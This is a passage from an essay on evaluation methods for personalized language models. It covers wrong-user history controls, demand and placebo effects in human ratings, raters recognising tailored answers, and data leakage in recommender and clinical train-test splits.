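A researcher who ran only the random swap would report an advantage of 10.1 points for the user's own history. The advantage falls to 3.6 points against a similar user's history and to 0.9 against articles by strangers in the same categories. The more cautious of two 95% intervals for the 0.9-point advantage runs from −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

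Accuracy was 8.7 points higher with only the category names from the user's own history than with only those from a random user's. The category names reproduced 86% of the random swap's 10.1-point gap without any text the user had read or written.

The same pattern appears in individual questions. For 236 test articles, the correct category appeared in the user's own history but not in the similar user's, and the model scored 9.6 points higher with the user's own history. For another 183, the correct category appeared only in the similar user's history, and the model scored 4.6 points higher with that one. The model benefited from a history that included the correct category, whoever the history belonged to. It wasn't simply picking the most common category in the history, since that rule gets only 43.6% right.

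Matching a person's topics could count as individual fit, since the subjects people care about are part of who they are, and a system that knows them may save the person some explaining. In a conversation, however, the question usually reveals the topic. A developer who claims that a system has learned someone's taste needs to show that it does better with that person's history than with the history of a stranger who has the same interests.

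### Users in the training data and users outside it

All 323 test users also had articles in the training data. Romanova and colleagues therefore divided the users into two halves, trained models on one half at a time, and tested each model on both. This table gives the lead of a user's own history over each alternative, in accuracy points with 95% intervals:

| Alternative | Seen users | Unseen users |
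|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| History hidden | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite, same categories | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For seen users, their own history was 3.2 points better than a similar user's. For unseen users, the difference was 0.65 points, which is inconclusive because the interval includes both a two-point benefit and a small loss. These models also learned from only half the users, so they may have been worse at using anyone's history.

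The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on random swaps. Among unseen users, the random swap produced a large, statistically clear gap of 7.9 points, even though using their own history was barely better than using none.

Another test suggests why seen users might do better. Romanova and colleagues trained models after replacing each user's history with that of a similar stranger, always the same one for that user. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as good as the 79.4% with real histories, but it fell to 76.1% when these models received the users' real histories. A borrowed history can apparently identify the user, so the model learns which categories go with it even if it contains nothing about that user. The models may also have learned the strangers' usual subjects, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

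The news task may not be typical. On four other LaMP tasks (choosing citations, predicting product ratings, and writing headlines and paper titles), a user's own history and a random one gave almost the same results. In a small trial of movie tagging for unseen users, with a single training run, accuracy was 50.0% with a user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. Having a history raised accuracy by about five points, the same kind of gain as Ana and Ben's 7 points, and whose history it was made no visible difference.

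### When a wrong history is worse than none

The swap formula gives the average individual fit only if a stranger's history is neutral. If a stranger's history makes the output worse for the rater than its general quality would suggest, f₁₂ and f₂₁ are negative. Subtracting them makes the contrast larger, because it then includes the harm done by the stranger's history as well as the benefit of the rater's own.

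In the news experiment, most of the accuracy gap between using a user's own history and using a random user's history came from the harm done by the wrong history. The model trained without history got 77.1% right. A user's own history added 2.3 points to that, and a random user's history subtracted 7.9, which is 78% of the gap. The benefit of the right history looks about twice as large, at 4.8 points, when the baseline is a model that has learned to rely on history but has it hidden, because hiding the history also lowers accuracy.

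People also react badly to messages written for somebody else. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, who each read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts, and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man got posts meant for a young, nonreligious, left-leaning woman. Participants did not know that any post was tailored. They rated how persuasive each post was, marked it with "like", "neutral" or "dislike", and could donate any part of a 10-cent bonus.

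In the second experiment, participants rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts out of 7, giving averages of 4.93 for correctly tailored posts, 4.94 for generic posts and 4.55 for wrongly tailored posts. Correct tailoring brought no improvement over generic posts, so the 0.38-point gap between the two tailored versions came entirely from the harm done by the wrong profile. A study without generic posts would have shown only a clear advantage for the right profile. Reactions, measured from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), followed a similar pattern, with averages of 0.68, 0.65 and 0.46, so harm from the wrong profile accounted for most of that gap too.

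Donations in the same experiment showed the opposite pattern. Correctly tailored posts, including those written by people, received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1%, and wrongly tailored posts 11.0%. Almost all of the gap between correct and wrong tailoring therefore came from the benefit of correct tailoring. In the first experiment, however, wrong tailoring reduced donations and correct tailoring did not significantly raise them. Because the share of the gap due to harm from wrong tailoring varies across measures and experiments, a study needs a generic arm to measure it and cannot rely on a fixed correction.

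Caffier and colleagues found no significant effect of tailoring, whether right or wrong, on how persuasive the human-written posts seemed. The model may have relied on the profile more than the human writers did. If so, a developer could increase the swap contrast by making a system use its profiles more crudely, without benefiting the people the profiles describe.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm of an ordinary swap. It deliberately used opposite profiles as the wrong ones, while a random stranger will often share a person's gender or politics. Its posts also addressed broad demographic groups and didn't draw on anyone's actual history. For Ana and Ben, the swapped versions still beat the generic system by 7 points on average, so their ratings don't suggest that a stranger's history made the output worse than using no history.

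### Replacing one record at a time

Histories from other people can also help. Romanova and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which relevant records from other users' histories improved results on two LaMP tasks and worsened them on four. A past review with its star rating, for instance, shows a model what a rating task looks like, no matter who wrote it. A comparison with an empty history would count this gain in general quality as personalization.

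In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of swap as a control in training ENOUGH, a system that decides which of a user's past records to put in the prompt and when to stop adding them. To test whether a record is personal, they replace it with records from three other users and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The replacements match the original in task, content, relevance to the current question, length and, where known, date, but not necessarily in what the user did. For a product review, the replacement is a similar review that may give a different number of stars, so the taste can vary while the topic stays roughly constant.

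For each record, they calculate its gain: how much more probable the user's real answer becomes, on a log scale, when the record joins the prompt. The personal value of a record is then

max(0, gain of own record) − average of max(0, gain of matched record)

Replacing negative gains with zero keeps harmful swaps from inflating a record's credit. If a user's own record has a gain of 0.03 and each stranger's record has a gain of −0.05, plain subtraction gives 0.08, while this formula gives 0.03. A record also gets no credit unless the user's complete selection does better than an empty history.

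To check the result, Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of history across six LaMP tasks. Users' own records raised the log probability of the real answer by 0.041 per token over no history. Matched records from other users raised it by 0.024, so more than half the gain did not depend on whose records they were. Random records from other users raised it by 0.012, and replacing the whole history with another user's raised it by 0.005. The apparent advantage of a user's own records was therefore 0.029 over random records but 0.017 over matched ones. On a task performance index where the user's own records score 100, matched records scored 99.1 and another user's whole history scored 98.0.

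The 0.017 may underestimate personal value. The comparison includes only the 87.5% of records that had three acceptable matches, and records that resemble nobody else's could well be the most informative about a person. As in the news experiment, the scores measure agreement with recorded answers, such as the headline a user wrote.

Liu and colleagues also collected human judgments, but these compared the output of ENOUGH with that of PURPLE, another method of selecting records. Three annotators judged each of 200 news headlines and 200 paraphrased tweets without knowing which method had produced which text. The annotators were not the users themselves and relied on reading each user's history. On consistency with the user's style, ENOUGH won 61.3% of the headline comparisons, tied 21.0% and lost 17.7%, a win rate of about 72% if ties count as half. The result for tweets was nearly the same.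 Because both methods worked from the user's own records, these votes do not show whether a stranger's records would have done as well.

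## Demand effects and the belief that an answer was made for you

A wrong-user control cancels any bonus that raters give to output for looking personalized, provided the output looks equally personalized with either history. That condition fails when raters recognize themselves in one of the answers. If a teacher in Leeds reads one answer that mentions Leeds and teaching and another that doesn't, the teacher can guess which one drew on their history. They may then rate that answer higher because they want to help the researchers get their result, or because they sincerely like an answer more when it seems meant for them.

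### How a guess could reach the win rate

In 1959, the psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey to participants what an experiment is about, as Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) recount in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, a paper on human-computer interaction. These cues include rumors, the setting, the instructions, the experimenter's behavior and, above all, the procedure itself. Many participants hope the study will succeed and try to produce what they take to be the right results. Others resent the experimenter and try to prove the hypothesis wrong.

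In a same-user study, a demand effect in favor of the personalized system would take four steps:

1. The participant supplies ratings, messages or writing.
2. The participant infers that the study tests how well a system adapted to this material.
3. The participant recognizes the adapted output.
4. The participant favors that output because of the guess.

Participants supply their data as part of the design. They may plausibly infer the study's purpose, and the instructions in FSPO revealed it, but for most studies this is an assumption. Few experiments have directly tested whether participants recognize which answer was made for them. The evidence on whether people favor what they think the researcher wants comes from other kinds of study, and it conflicts.

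A rough calculation shows how common the whole sequence would have to be. Suppose that in a share s of comparisons, participants complete all four steps and pick the adapted output whatever its merits. In the rest, they have no preference on average. Then

win rate = s + (1 − s) × 50%

To produce FSPO's 68.2%, s would have to be 36%. Even if 70% of participants guessed the purpose and 70% of those recognized the adapted answer, about three quarters of the people who did both would have to choose it for that reason alone. That is a lot to expect of anonymous online workers. But in PRISM-X, the personalized model beat the pooled model in only 51% of ranked pairs, which an s of 2% would be enough to produce. Demand effects are therefore a weak explanation for a large win over a generic system, but they could easily account for the small differences used to measure individual fit.

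### Two identical videos

To measure the effect directly, Dell and colleagues interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, in 2011: 250 auto rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute. In the first experiment, an interviewer showed each of 200 men the same 21-second music video on two identical phones, and said that one phone used "my new player". The order was random. The interviewer then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

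Of the 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The interviewer's supposed product therefore got about 2.5 times as many votes as its rival. With ties counted as half, that is a win rate of 65.5% for a product identical to its competitor, not far below the 68.2% and 68.8% that FSPO and DITTO achieved. The bias depended on who was asking and who was answering:

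| Participants | Interviewer | Preferred interviewer's video | Preferred other video | Same | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 | 78% |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 | 64% |
| Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 | 60% |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 | 60% |

Drivers chose the interviewer's video five times as often as the other one when the interviewer was foreign and used a translator. The overall bias is clearly statistically significant in this experiment, but the differences between the rows are not.

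In the second experiment, one video was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither video, only 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the worse one. When the foreign interviewer claimed it, 27 of 50 drivers preferred it and 19 preferred the better one. With the local interviewer, 18 drivers chose the worse video and 29 the better one. Among students, the foreign interviewer's claim raised the number who preferred the worse video from 1 of 50 to 10 of 50.

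The bias affected choices even when the interviewer's video was obviously worse. Among drivers with the foreign interviewer, the claim moved the win rate by 28 points when the videos were identical, assuming an even split without the claim, and by 42 points when the interviewer's video was obviously worse. Among students, the shifts were 14 and 18 points.

Participants also gave detailed reasons for preferring one of two identical videos. A student praised the frame rate and the resolution, and a driver found the colors on the other phone too light. Dell and colleagues conclude that many participants sincerely believed the interviewer's video was better. These comments can't establish sincerity, since a polite participant would also look for reasons. But they do mean that a rater's convincing explanation for preferring a personalized answer is poor evidence that the answer is better.

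These numbers apply only partly to online evaluation. The interviewer stood in front of the participant, named the favored product and, in the strongest condition, had much higher social status. Dell and colleagues can't say whether status or the presence of a translator made the difference. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women. Raters on Prolific are anonymous and don't meet the researchers, who rarely say which answer is theirs. Among same-user studies, the closest counterpart would be one in which a developer demonstrates a prototype in person. DITTO's participants, many of them PhD students, may fall between these two cases.

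### Claiming to adapt without adapting

Participants may like a system more because they believe it adapts to them, even if they aren't trying to please anyone. This resembles the placebo effect in medicine, and researchers in human-computer interaction have borrowed the use of placebos to test for it. They describe a feature that doesn't exist and see whether ratings change.

In the first experiment of *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), 255 people (after exclusions) unscrambled letters to form words. The researchers told one group that nothing would adjust the puzzles, another that the difficulty would follow their errors, and a third that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through the webcam and choose puzzles accordingly. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

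Both groups with an imaginary assistant agreed more strongly than the control group that the puzzles had adapted well. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.30 in the group told that the puzzles adapted to their errors, 4.00 in the group given the webcam story and 3.54 in the control group, which had no supposed adaptation. The webcam group in particular felt that the puzzles had responded to their stress. The groups' puzzle results did not differ significantly, and only the group told about adaptation to errors rated its own performance higher than the control group did.

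In the second experiment, 75 people solved puzzles both with and without the webcam story, in random order. They expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved 61.2% and 60.8%, or between 24 and 25 puzzles each time. Their opinion of their performance fell after they tried the puzzles, but by about the same amount in both conditions, so they still believed they did better with the AI.

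Kosch and colleagues review earlier studies with similar results. Players found a game more immersive after Denisova and colleagues falsely told them that it adapted to their performance. Fake power-ups raised players' heart rates in experiments by Duarte and colleagues. Users of a social media feed were more satisfied when they had settings for prioritizing posts, even if the settings did nothing. People also preferred a robot described as having many features to the same robot described as having few. However, when Michalco and colleagues showed people high ratings for a game before they played it, the ratings improved people's opinions of an enjoyable game but worsened their opinions of a poor one.

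The placebo experiments show that telling people a system adapts can raise ratings even when it doesn't, but they don't separate a sincere placebo effect from a wish to please. Kosch and colleagues described to participants what the other groups would get, then immediately asked whether they would do better than those groups. A participant who believed the story and one who politely went along with it would give the same answer.

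Newer evidence on language models is less direct. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people in Britain a choice between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both ran on GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 participants who also saw energy labels, the 68 who picked the efficient three-star chatbot were less satisfied than those who picked the five-star one (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). The two groups sent about the same number of messages. Because participants chose their own chatbot, those who picked the efficient one may be harder to please. The star ratings also described general performance rather than adaptation to the user.

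Kelley and colleagues gave some people a stranger's profile, and most of them still found the assistant tailored to them. Participants in PRISM-X credited even the pooled model with knowing their preferences. Both results suggest that people infer personalization from good or specific answers. This makes the 79.4% agreement in PRISM-X between the favorite answer and the one that felt most personalized harder to interpret, because liking an answer may have led people to believe it was personalized, rather than the other way around.

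### When belief and treatment change together

Researchers sometimes tell participants exactly how the personalized system works, so that nobody misunderstands it. The personalized and generic conditions then differ both in what the system does and in what participants believe it does. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), participants read two articles with opposing views, highlighted whatever seemed important and wrote an essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. The personalized AI drew only on the passages a participant had highlighted, while the baseline AI drew on the full articles. Participants in both conditions knew which material the AI would use.

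The 24 people in the personalized condition behaved very differently from the 22 in the baseline condition, even before they had received any suggestions:

| Measure | Personalized | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Number of highlights | 23.0 | 7.2 |
| Share of the text highlighted | 45% | 5% |
| Reading time | 570 seconds | 393 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted | 49% | 31% |
| Unrevised AI text in the essay | 92% | 71% |
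| Sense of ownership, out of 7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Participants highlighted before they saw any suggestions, so the suggestions can't explain the differences in the first three rows. They highlighted more because they knew the AI would use the highlights, which Qin and colleagues call "feeding the AI". Their belief therefore changed the conditioning history. The later differences in acceptance and ownership could come from the suggestions, the belief that they were personal, or having spent the reading phase collecting material for the AI.

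Qin and colleagues also removed four people who were unsure how the suggestions were made or gave the wrong answer. This was a sensible check on whether the instructions worked, but it removed the only people whose beliefs about the system didn't match the treatment they received. They acknowledge that people who knew less about the mechanism might have behaved differently. Separating the effects of belief and treatment would require groups in which participants' beliefs vary independently of what the system does, as a later section explains.

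This experiment provides no evidence that people favor a system because they have put work into it, although effort often makes people value the result. The personalized group put more effort into highlighting and felt less authorship of their essays. Within that group, people who had highlighted more of the text reported less ownership and less satisfaction (both correlations were about −0.45). The conditions did not differ significantly in average satisfaction, ratings of the AI's performance, or ratings of how well it matched participants' ideas. With 46 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people judge a system more generously when they have supplied data for it.

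### Hints that changed nothing

The largest online experiments on demand effects found much smaller effects than the interviews in Bangalore did. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some saw a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Mummolo and Peterson told some participants, chosen at random, about the purpose of the experiment, giving them anything from a hint to a full statement of the hypothesis.

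The information did not change the results. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants money for answering as the researchers expected. The payments sometimes made a detectable difference, but not on average across all the experiments. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same pattern on Prolific, where FSPO's participants came from. People who learned the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the study was testing, but not their behavior, judgments or attitudes.

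These results are hard to dismiss because the researchers told participants the hypothesis, and participants still didn't act on it. Mummolo and Peterson suggest several reasons. Participants in a survey experiment usually see only one version of the material, so they have to imagine the other to know which answer would support the hypothesis. They also have no interviewer to give them subtle cues, and they may not care whether the researcher is right.

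Same-user studies remove the first of these obstacles. Participants see both answers side by side and can help the researcher just by choosing the one that seems personal. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* discusses whether showing the same person several conditions adds demand effects. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston had largely dismissed that worry in earlier work, but they relied on six experiments with fairly experienced survey takers. The reassuring results come mostly from studies with different designs, though this doesn't establish that side-by-side comparisons are biased.

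*Hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a blog post, suggests that the online participants in Mummolo and Peterson's research may not have responded to hints because they weren't paying attention. If so, the finding would not apply to people who read carefully. Same-user studies need careful readers, and participants are likely to pay more attention to an answer about their own lives than to a survey about strangers.

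The size of the difference being tested also matters. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* describes an attempt to distort four classic results by pushing the two groups in each experiment in opposite directions. The pressure never removed or reversed a real effect, whether participants came from a laboratory, Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. But in the larger online samples, it produced false positives where the true difference was close to zero. The true difference is often that small when comparing a personalized model with a pooled one, or a person's own history with a similar stranger's.

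### Putting bounds on the effect

Researchers can rarely find out what every participant guessed. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, instead propose creating demand deliberately, in both directions, and measuring how far answers move. If the deliberate demand is at least as strong as any hidden demand, the answer participants would have given without demand lies between the two results.

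The method can be applied to an invented same-user study with a wrong-user control. Some participants compare the generic system with a version built from their own history, and others compare it with a version built from a stranger's. Within each group, the researchers tell a third of participants that they expect them to choose the adapted answer less often than they normally would, tell another third that they expect more, and give the rest no hint. Suppose the adapted answer gets these win rates:

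| History | Expected less | No hint | Expected more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Stranger's | 55% | 58% | 62% |

With participants' own histories, the win rate without demand lies between 58% and 67%. Both figures are above 50%, so demand alone can't explain the preference over the generic system. The advantage of the right history over the wrong one is less secure. Without hints it is 64 − 58 = 6 points. The bounds allow for demand that pushes the two groups in opposite directions:

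lowest advantage = 58 − 62 = −4 points

highest advantage = 67 − 55 = 12 points

The personalized system could therefore be better than the generic one beyond reasonable doubt, with no evidence left that it fits individuals. The wide range assumes the worst case. If hidden demand affects both groups equally, it cancels out and the 6 points remain, but it won't cancel out if participants recognize the adapted answer only when it contains their own facts.

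de Quidt and colleagues tried the method on eleven standard tasks, mostly economic games, with about 19,000 people online. A "weak" push told participants what the researchers expected. A "strong" one told them that they would "do us a favor" by choosing more, or less, than usual. The gap between the upward and downward versions averaged 0.13 standard deviations for the weak push and 0.6 for the strong one. For a win rate near 68%, a single choice has a standard deviation of about 47 percentage points, so the two gaps correspond to roughly 6 and 28 points. FSPO's lead over an even split was 18 points. Demand of the weak kind could not have produced it, but demand of the strong kind could. The conversion is only a guide, since dividing money is a different task from comparing two answers.

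Participants may also do the opposite of what researchers ask, which would make the bounds wrong, but this seems uncommon. In the online appendix to the same paper, 180 of 266 people in a game about sharing money moved in the requested direction and 7 moved against it. In a game about risk, the counts were 146 and 16 out of 247. So people online respond to researchers' wishes when the wishes are explicit enough.

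The method is especially hard to apply to personalization because it assumes that the hints change only participants' wish to comply, not their underlying preference. But telling people that one of two answers was adapted to them may also make them like that answer more, as the placebo experiments suggest. The bounds would then reflect both a wish to please and a sincere change in preference. The hints would also have little effect if participants couldn't tell which answer was adapted, so narrow bounds could mean either that participants are independent-minded or that they didn't know which answer to choose.

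The newest review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that demand effects probably have a limited impact on ordinary experiments, that good design is normally enough to deal with them, and that researchers can bound the effects where doubts remain. But good design usually includes keeping participants from knowing which condition is which, and this is unusually hard when the output is personalized.

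### Raters who recognize themselves

Researchers usually try to blind participants by calling the systems "Model A" and "Model B" and shuffling their positions. This hides the names but not the content, and a reader notices an answer that mentions their dog, their job or last month's trip. Style can also reveal which system is personalized. DITTO learned from emails that participants had supplied, so one of its outputs might have contained a greeting or sign-off that the participant always used.

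The risk differs between methods. A system with a written profile in its prompt can repeat facts from the profile word for word. The small learned vectors in PRISM-X held hardly any facts to repeat. In the pilot by Balepur and colleagues, highlighting showed readers exactly what the system had adapted.

A small experiment in a Connecticut school tested recognition more directly. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts*, Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi (2024) asked 23 pupils aged 11 to 13 to choose four times between two versions of a paragraph. GPT-4 used each pupil's choices to write a profile of how they liked to learn, and also wrote the opposite profile. The pupils then chose twice between a generic text and one that GPT-4 had rewritten. For 12 pupils the rewritten text followed their own profile, and for 11 it followed the opposite one. Finally,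 every pupil saw both profiles and picked the one that described them better.

Fourteen of the 23 pupils picked their own profile, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.405). The sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Of the 12 pupils who had just read texts matched to their profile, 9 picked correctly, compared with 5 of the 11 who had read mismatched texts. This difference is also uncertain, but Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the texts may have influenced what pupils recognized as their own preferences.

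The same pupils chose the rewritten text in 15 of 24 cases when it matched their profile and in 8 of 22 when it didn't (one-sided p = 0.059). If that difference is real, people can prefer text that suits them without being able to identify the description behind it, which would be evidence against demand effects as the explanation. But recognizing a summary of one's learning style is harder than recognizing one's own hometown in an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that repeat personal details.

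Swapping histories doesn't restore blinding in such systems, because a stranger's details are as easy to notice as one's own. A nurse who reads "as a Java developer, you'll find this familiar" knows at once that something is wrong. The nurse may rate the answer lower because it is irrelevant, because it seems careless or because the nurse can tell that the study is about personalization. Researchers can know whether a swap has kept participants' belief that an answer was made for them equal across versions only by asking how tailored each version seems, as Kelley and colleagues did.

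Removing every recognizable detail before the rating would solve the blinding problem, but it would also remove part of what the study is meant to measure. If a user has a peanut allergy, leaving peanuts out of a recipe makes it better for that user and also reveals that it was personalized.

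## Memorized quirks, overlapping data and noisy ratings

Remembering a person's peanut allergy is useful because it will matter the next time they ask for a recipe. A conditioning history also contains things that won't matter again, such as a low rating someone gave because they were tired. A system can learn both types of information, and either can raise its score if the test resembles the history closely enough. The meaning of a win rate therefore depends on what the test judgments had in common with the ones the system learned from.

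### What a history contains

| What the system has learned | Example | Does it affect a later judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| A stable taste | Likes answers that get to the point | Yes |
| A fact | Is allergic to peanuts | Yes, while it stays true |
| A habit the person would not endorse | Keeps choosing the more flattering answer | Yes |
| A passing mood | Had no patience for long answers that evening | Only in the same sitting |
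| A rating error | Clicked the wrong button | Only if the test reuses that rating |

Personalization is meant to learn a person's stable tastes, and also facts about them, as long as the system keeps those facts up to date. Habits the person would not endorse are harder to deal with. For example, someone may pick the flattering answer every time and wish they didn't. Because the habit returns at every test, the person will keep choosing the answers of a system that caters to it, and no way of dividing the data will distinguish the habit from a taste. Researchers would have to ask the person about the habit itself.

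Moods and errors raise a score only when the test shares them with the training data. Suppose that stable taste explains 60% of the variance in a person's ratings, the mood of the day 20% and random error the other 20%. The mood here has to change which answers the person likes, since a mood that lowers every rating equally has no effect on choices. Now take a system that does nothing but memorize each rating and repeat it. Its correlation with the person's ratings depends on when they give them:

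- It is 1.0 on the ratings the system memorized.
- It is 0.8 if the person rates the same answers again in the same sitting, because the errors are new but the mood is the same.
- It is 0.6 if they rate them again on another day.

Only the last figure reflects taste alone. FSPO collected the labels and the test choices in one online session, so a passing mood could have helped the personalized model. That is unlikely in PRISM-X, where almost two years passed between the two.

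### Holding back items, dates or people

Developers can keep three kinds of data out of training, and each answers a different question:

| Data kept out of training | What the test estimates | What can still overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Some of each person's items | Performance for the same people on other questions from the same period | Moods, current interests, other people's later data |
| Everything after a certain date | Performance for the same people in the future | Lasting habits |
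| All data from some people | Performance for newcomers | The period, unless the developer also splits by date |

Researchers on recommender systems have names for two of these tests. Their classic method, collaborative filtering, predicts one person's ratings from other people's. Marlin (2004), in *Collaborative Filtering*, observed that most experiments trained a model on some of each user's ratings and tested it on the rest. Marlin called this weak generalization, because it measures only how well a method predicts further ratings by users in its training data. In a test of strong generalization, the developer trains the model without some of the users, then gives it part of each of those users' ratings and has it predict the rest. Marlin drew 30,000 users for the weak test and 5,000 for the strong one from EachMovie, a large collection of movie ratings.

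Some methods can't be evaluated with the strong test because they have no way to handle a user who was absent from training. A system that learns a vector for each user has this problem unless it can fit a new vector to a newcomer's first few ratings. By Marlin's definitions, FSPO's human study was a strong test and DITTO's was closer to a weak one.

Neither test corrects for which items people choose to rate. Marlin suspected that people mostly watch movies they expect to like and rate only what they have watched. If so, the held-out ratings represent the ratings people give but not their opinions of all movies. Chat histories probably have the same bias, because people tend to ask a chatbot questions they think it can answer.

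Training data can overlap with test data in time, which is easy to miss. Suppose Ana rated her last movie in 2015, and a developer tests whether a model can predict that rating after training on all other ratings. The model has no ratings from Ana's future, but it has Ben's ratings from 2020, some of them for movies that didn't exist when Ana made her last choice. In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined four common ways to split recommender data and concluded that only a single cutoff date for everyone prevents this leakage. Holding out whole users doesn't prevent it, because the remaining users' data may be more recent than the ratings being predicted.

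To measure the effect, Ji and colleagues took ten years of data from four datasets, which covered movies, local businesses, music and electronics. They tested four standard models on people whose last recorded action fell in the fifth year, training first on data up to the end of that year and then adding the later years one at a time. With the later data, all four models began to recommend items that had not yet appeared at the time of the test. When one model was trained with five extra years of data from the review site Yelp, 5,205 of its roughly 61,900 recommendations were for businesses that nobody had yet reviewed at that time.

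The leaked data raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. For that same model, a neural network called NeuMF, the leak raised the hit rate on music by between 40% and 66%. A hit means that the item the person chose is among the top 20 recommendations. On electronics, the change ranged from a 38% fall to a 14% rise. Leakage can lower accuracy because recommended items from the future take up places in the list but can never be hits. The ranking of the four models also changed with the amount of future data, so leakage can affect which method looks best. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 85 recommender papers from 2017 to 2019, which found that only 12.3% of papers split their data at a point in time.

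In same-user studies with live participants, people judge new outputs after training has ended, so their judgments can't have leaked into it. Leakage can occur when developers replay old logs to save the cost of recruiting participants. For example, a developer might take a user profile written in December, which mentions a move to Lisbon in June, and test it on a restaurant question the user asked that March. The profile would lead the assistant to recommend restaurants in Lisbon, which would have been useless to the user before the move. If the user had instead asked which city to move to, the profile would have revealed the answer.

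### Patients, records and the right split

The sharpest argument about whether to hold out all of a person's data has been in clinical machine learning, where datasets often contain hundreds of sensor readings from each patient. A record-wise split assigns individual readings to the training or test set at random, so most patients appear in both. A subject-wise split puts all of a patient's readings in the same set.

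*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compared record-wise and subject-wise splits on data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked and used stairs. The classifier had to identify the activity from the phone's motion sensors. With a record-wise split, its error rate was 2%, no matter how many people's data it had. With a subject-wise split, the error rate was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30.

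They explain the difference with an invented test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten readings. With a record-wise split, the classifier has already trained on other readings at 0.4 meters per second labeled "healthy", so it gets every answer right by recognizing the person. With a subject-wise split, it does no better than chance, as it would with a new patient.

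Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients, which let them measure the true error rate directly on new ones. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true rate, but the record-wise estimate was far too low. They then reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes and found that 28 had used record-wise splits. The median error in those papers was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in the papers that used subject-wise splits. The papers covered different diseases, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

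In the same journal, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presented separate views on the paper from two reviewers and a reply from Saeb's team. Little thought that Saeb and colleagues had misidentified the problem. If a classifier recognizes people instead of symptoms, the shortcut itself is the problem, and a different split can expose it but not fix it. A subject-wise split can also make the error look too high. People's readings tend to form separate clusters, so holding out one person may remove the only training data that resembled theirs. A subject-wise split can also miss other shortcuts. For example, if all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier can pass the test by detecting age.

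Varoquaux agreed that such shortcuts are a problem but argued that the split should depend on the tool's intended use. A tool for diagnosing new patients should be tested on new patients, while a tool for tracking a known patient should be tested on that patient's later readings. Saeb's team agreed, but added that a random record-wise split is wrong even for a known patient, because the model can then train on readings taken after the ones it is tested on.

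The figures from the smartphone data support both sides to some extent. When the classifier had data from only two people, a subject-wise split meant training on one person and testing on the other, so much of the 27% error probably came from the lack of variety in the training data, which is Little's point. But with 30 people the subject-wise error was still more than three times the record-wise error. Little's defense of record-wise splits also assumes that future readings will come from the same mixture of people, but a diagnostic tool will mostly be used on people who were not in the training data.

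The problem persists. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a 2026 review, describes two studies that pooled all participants' observations before splitting them at random. Other researchers use both record-wise and subject-wise splits. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation predicts long term survival in Gottingen minipigs*, a study of 24 animals, calls this the best current practice, on the grounds that record-wise results are too optimistic and subject-wise results too pessimistic.

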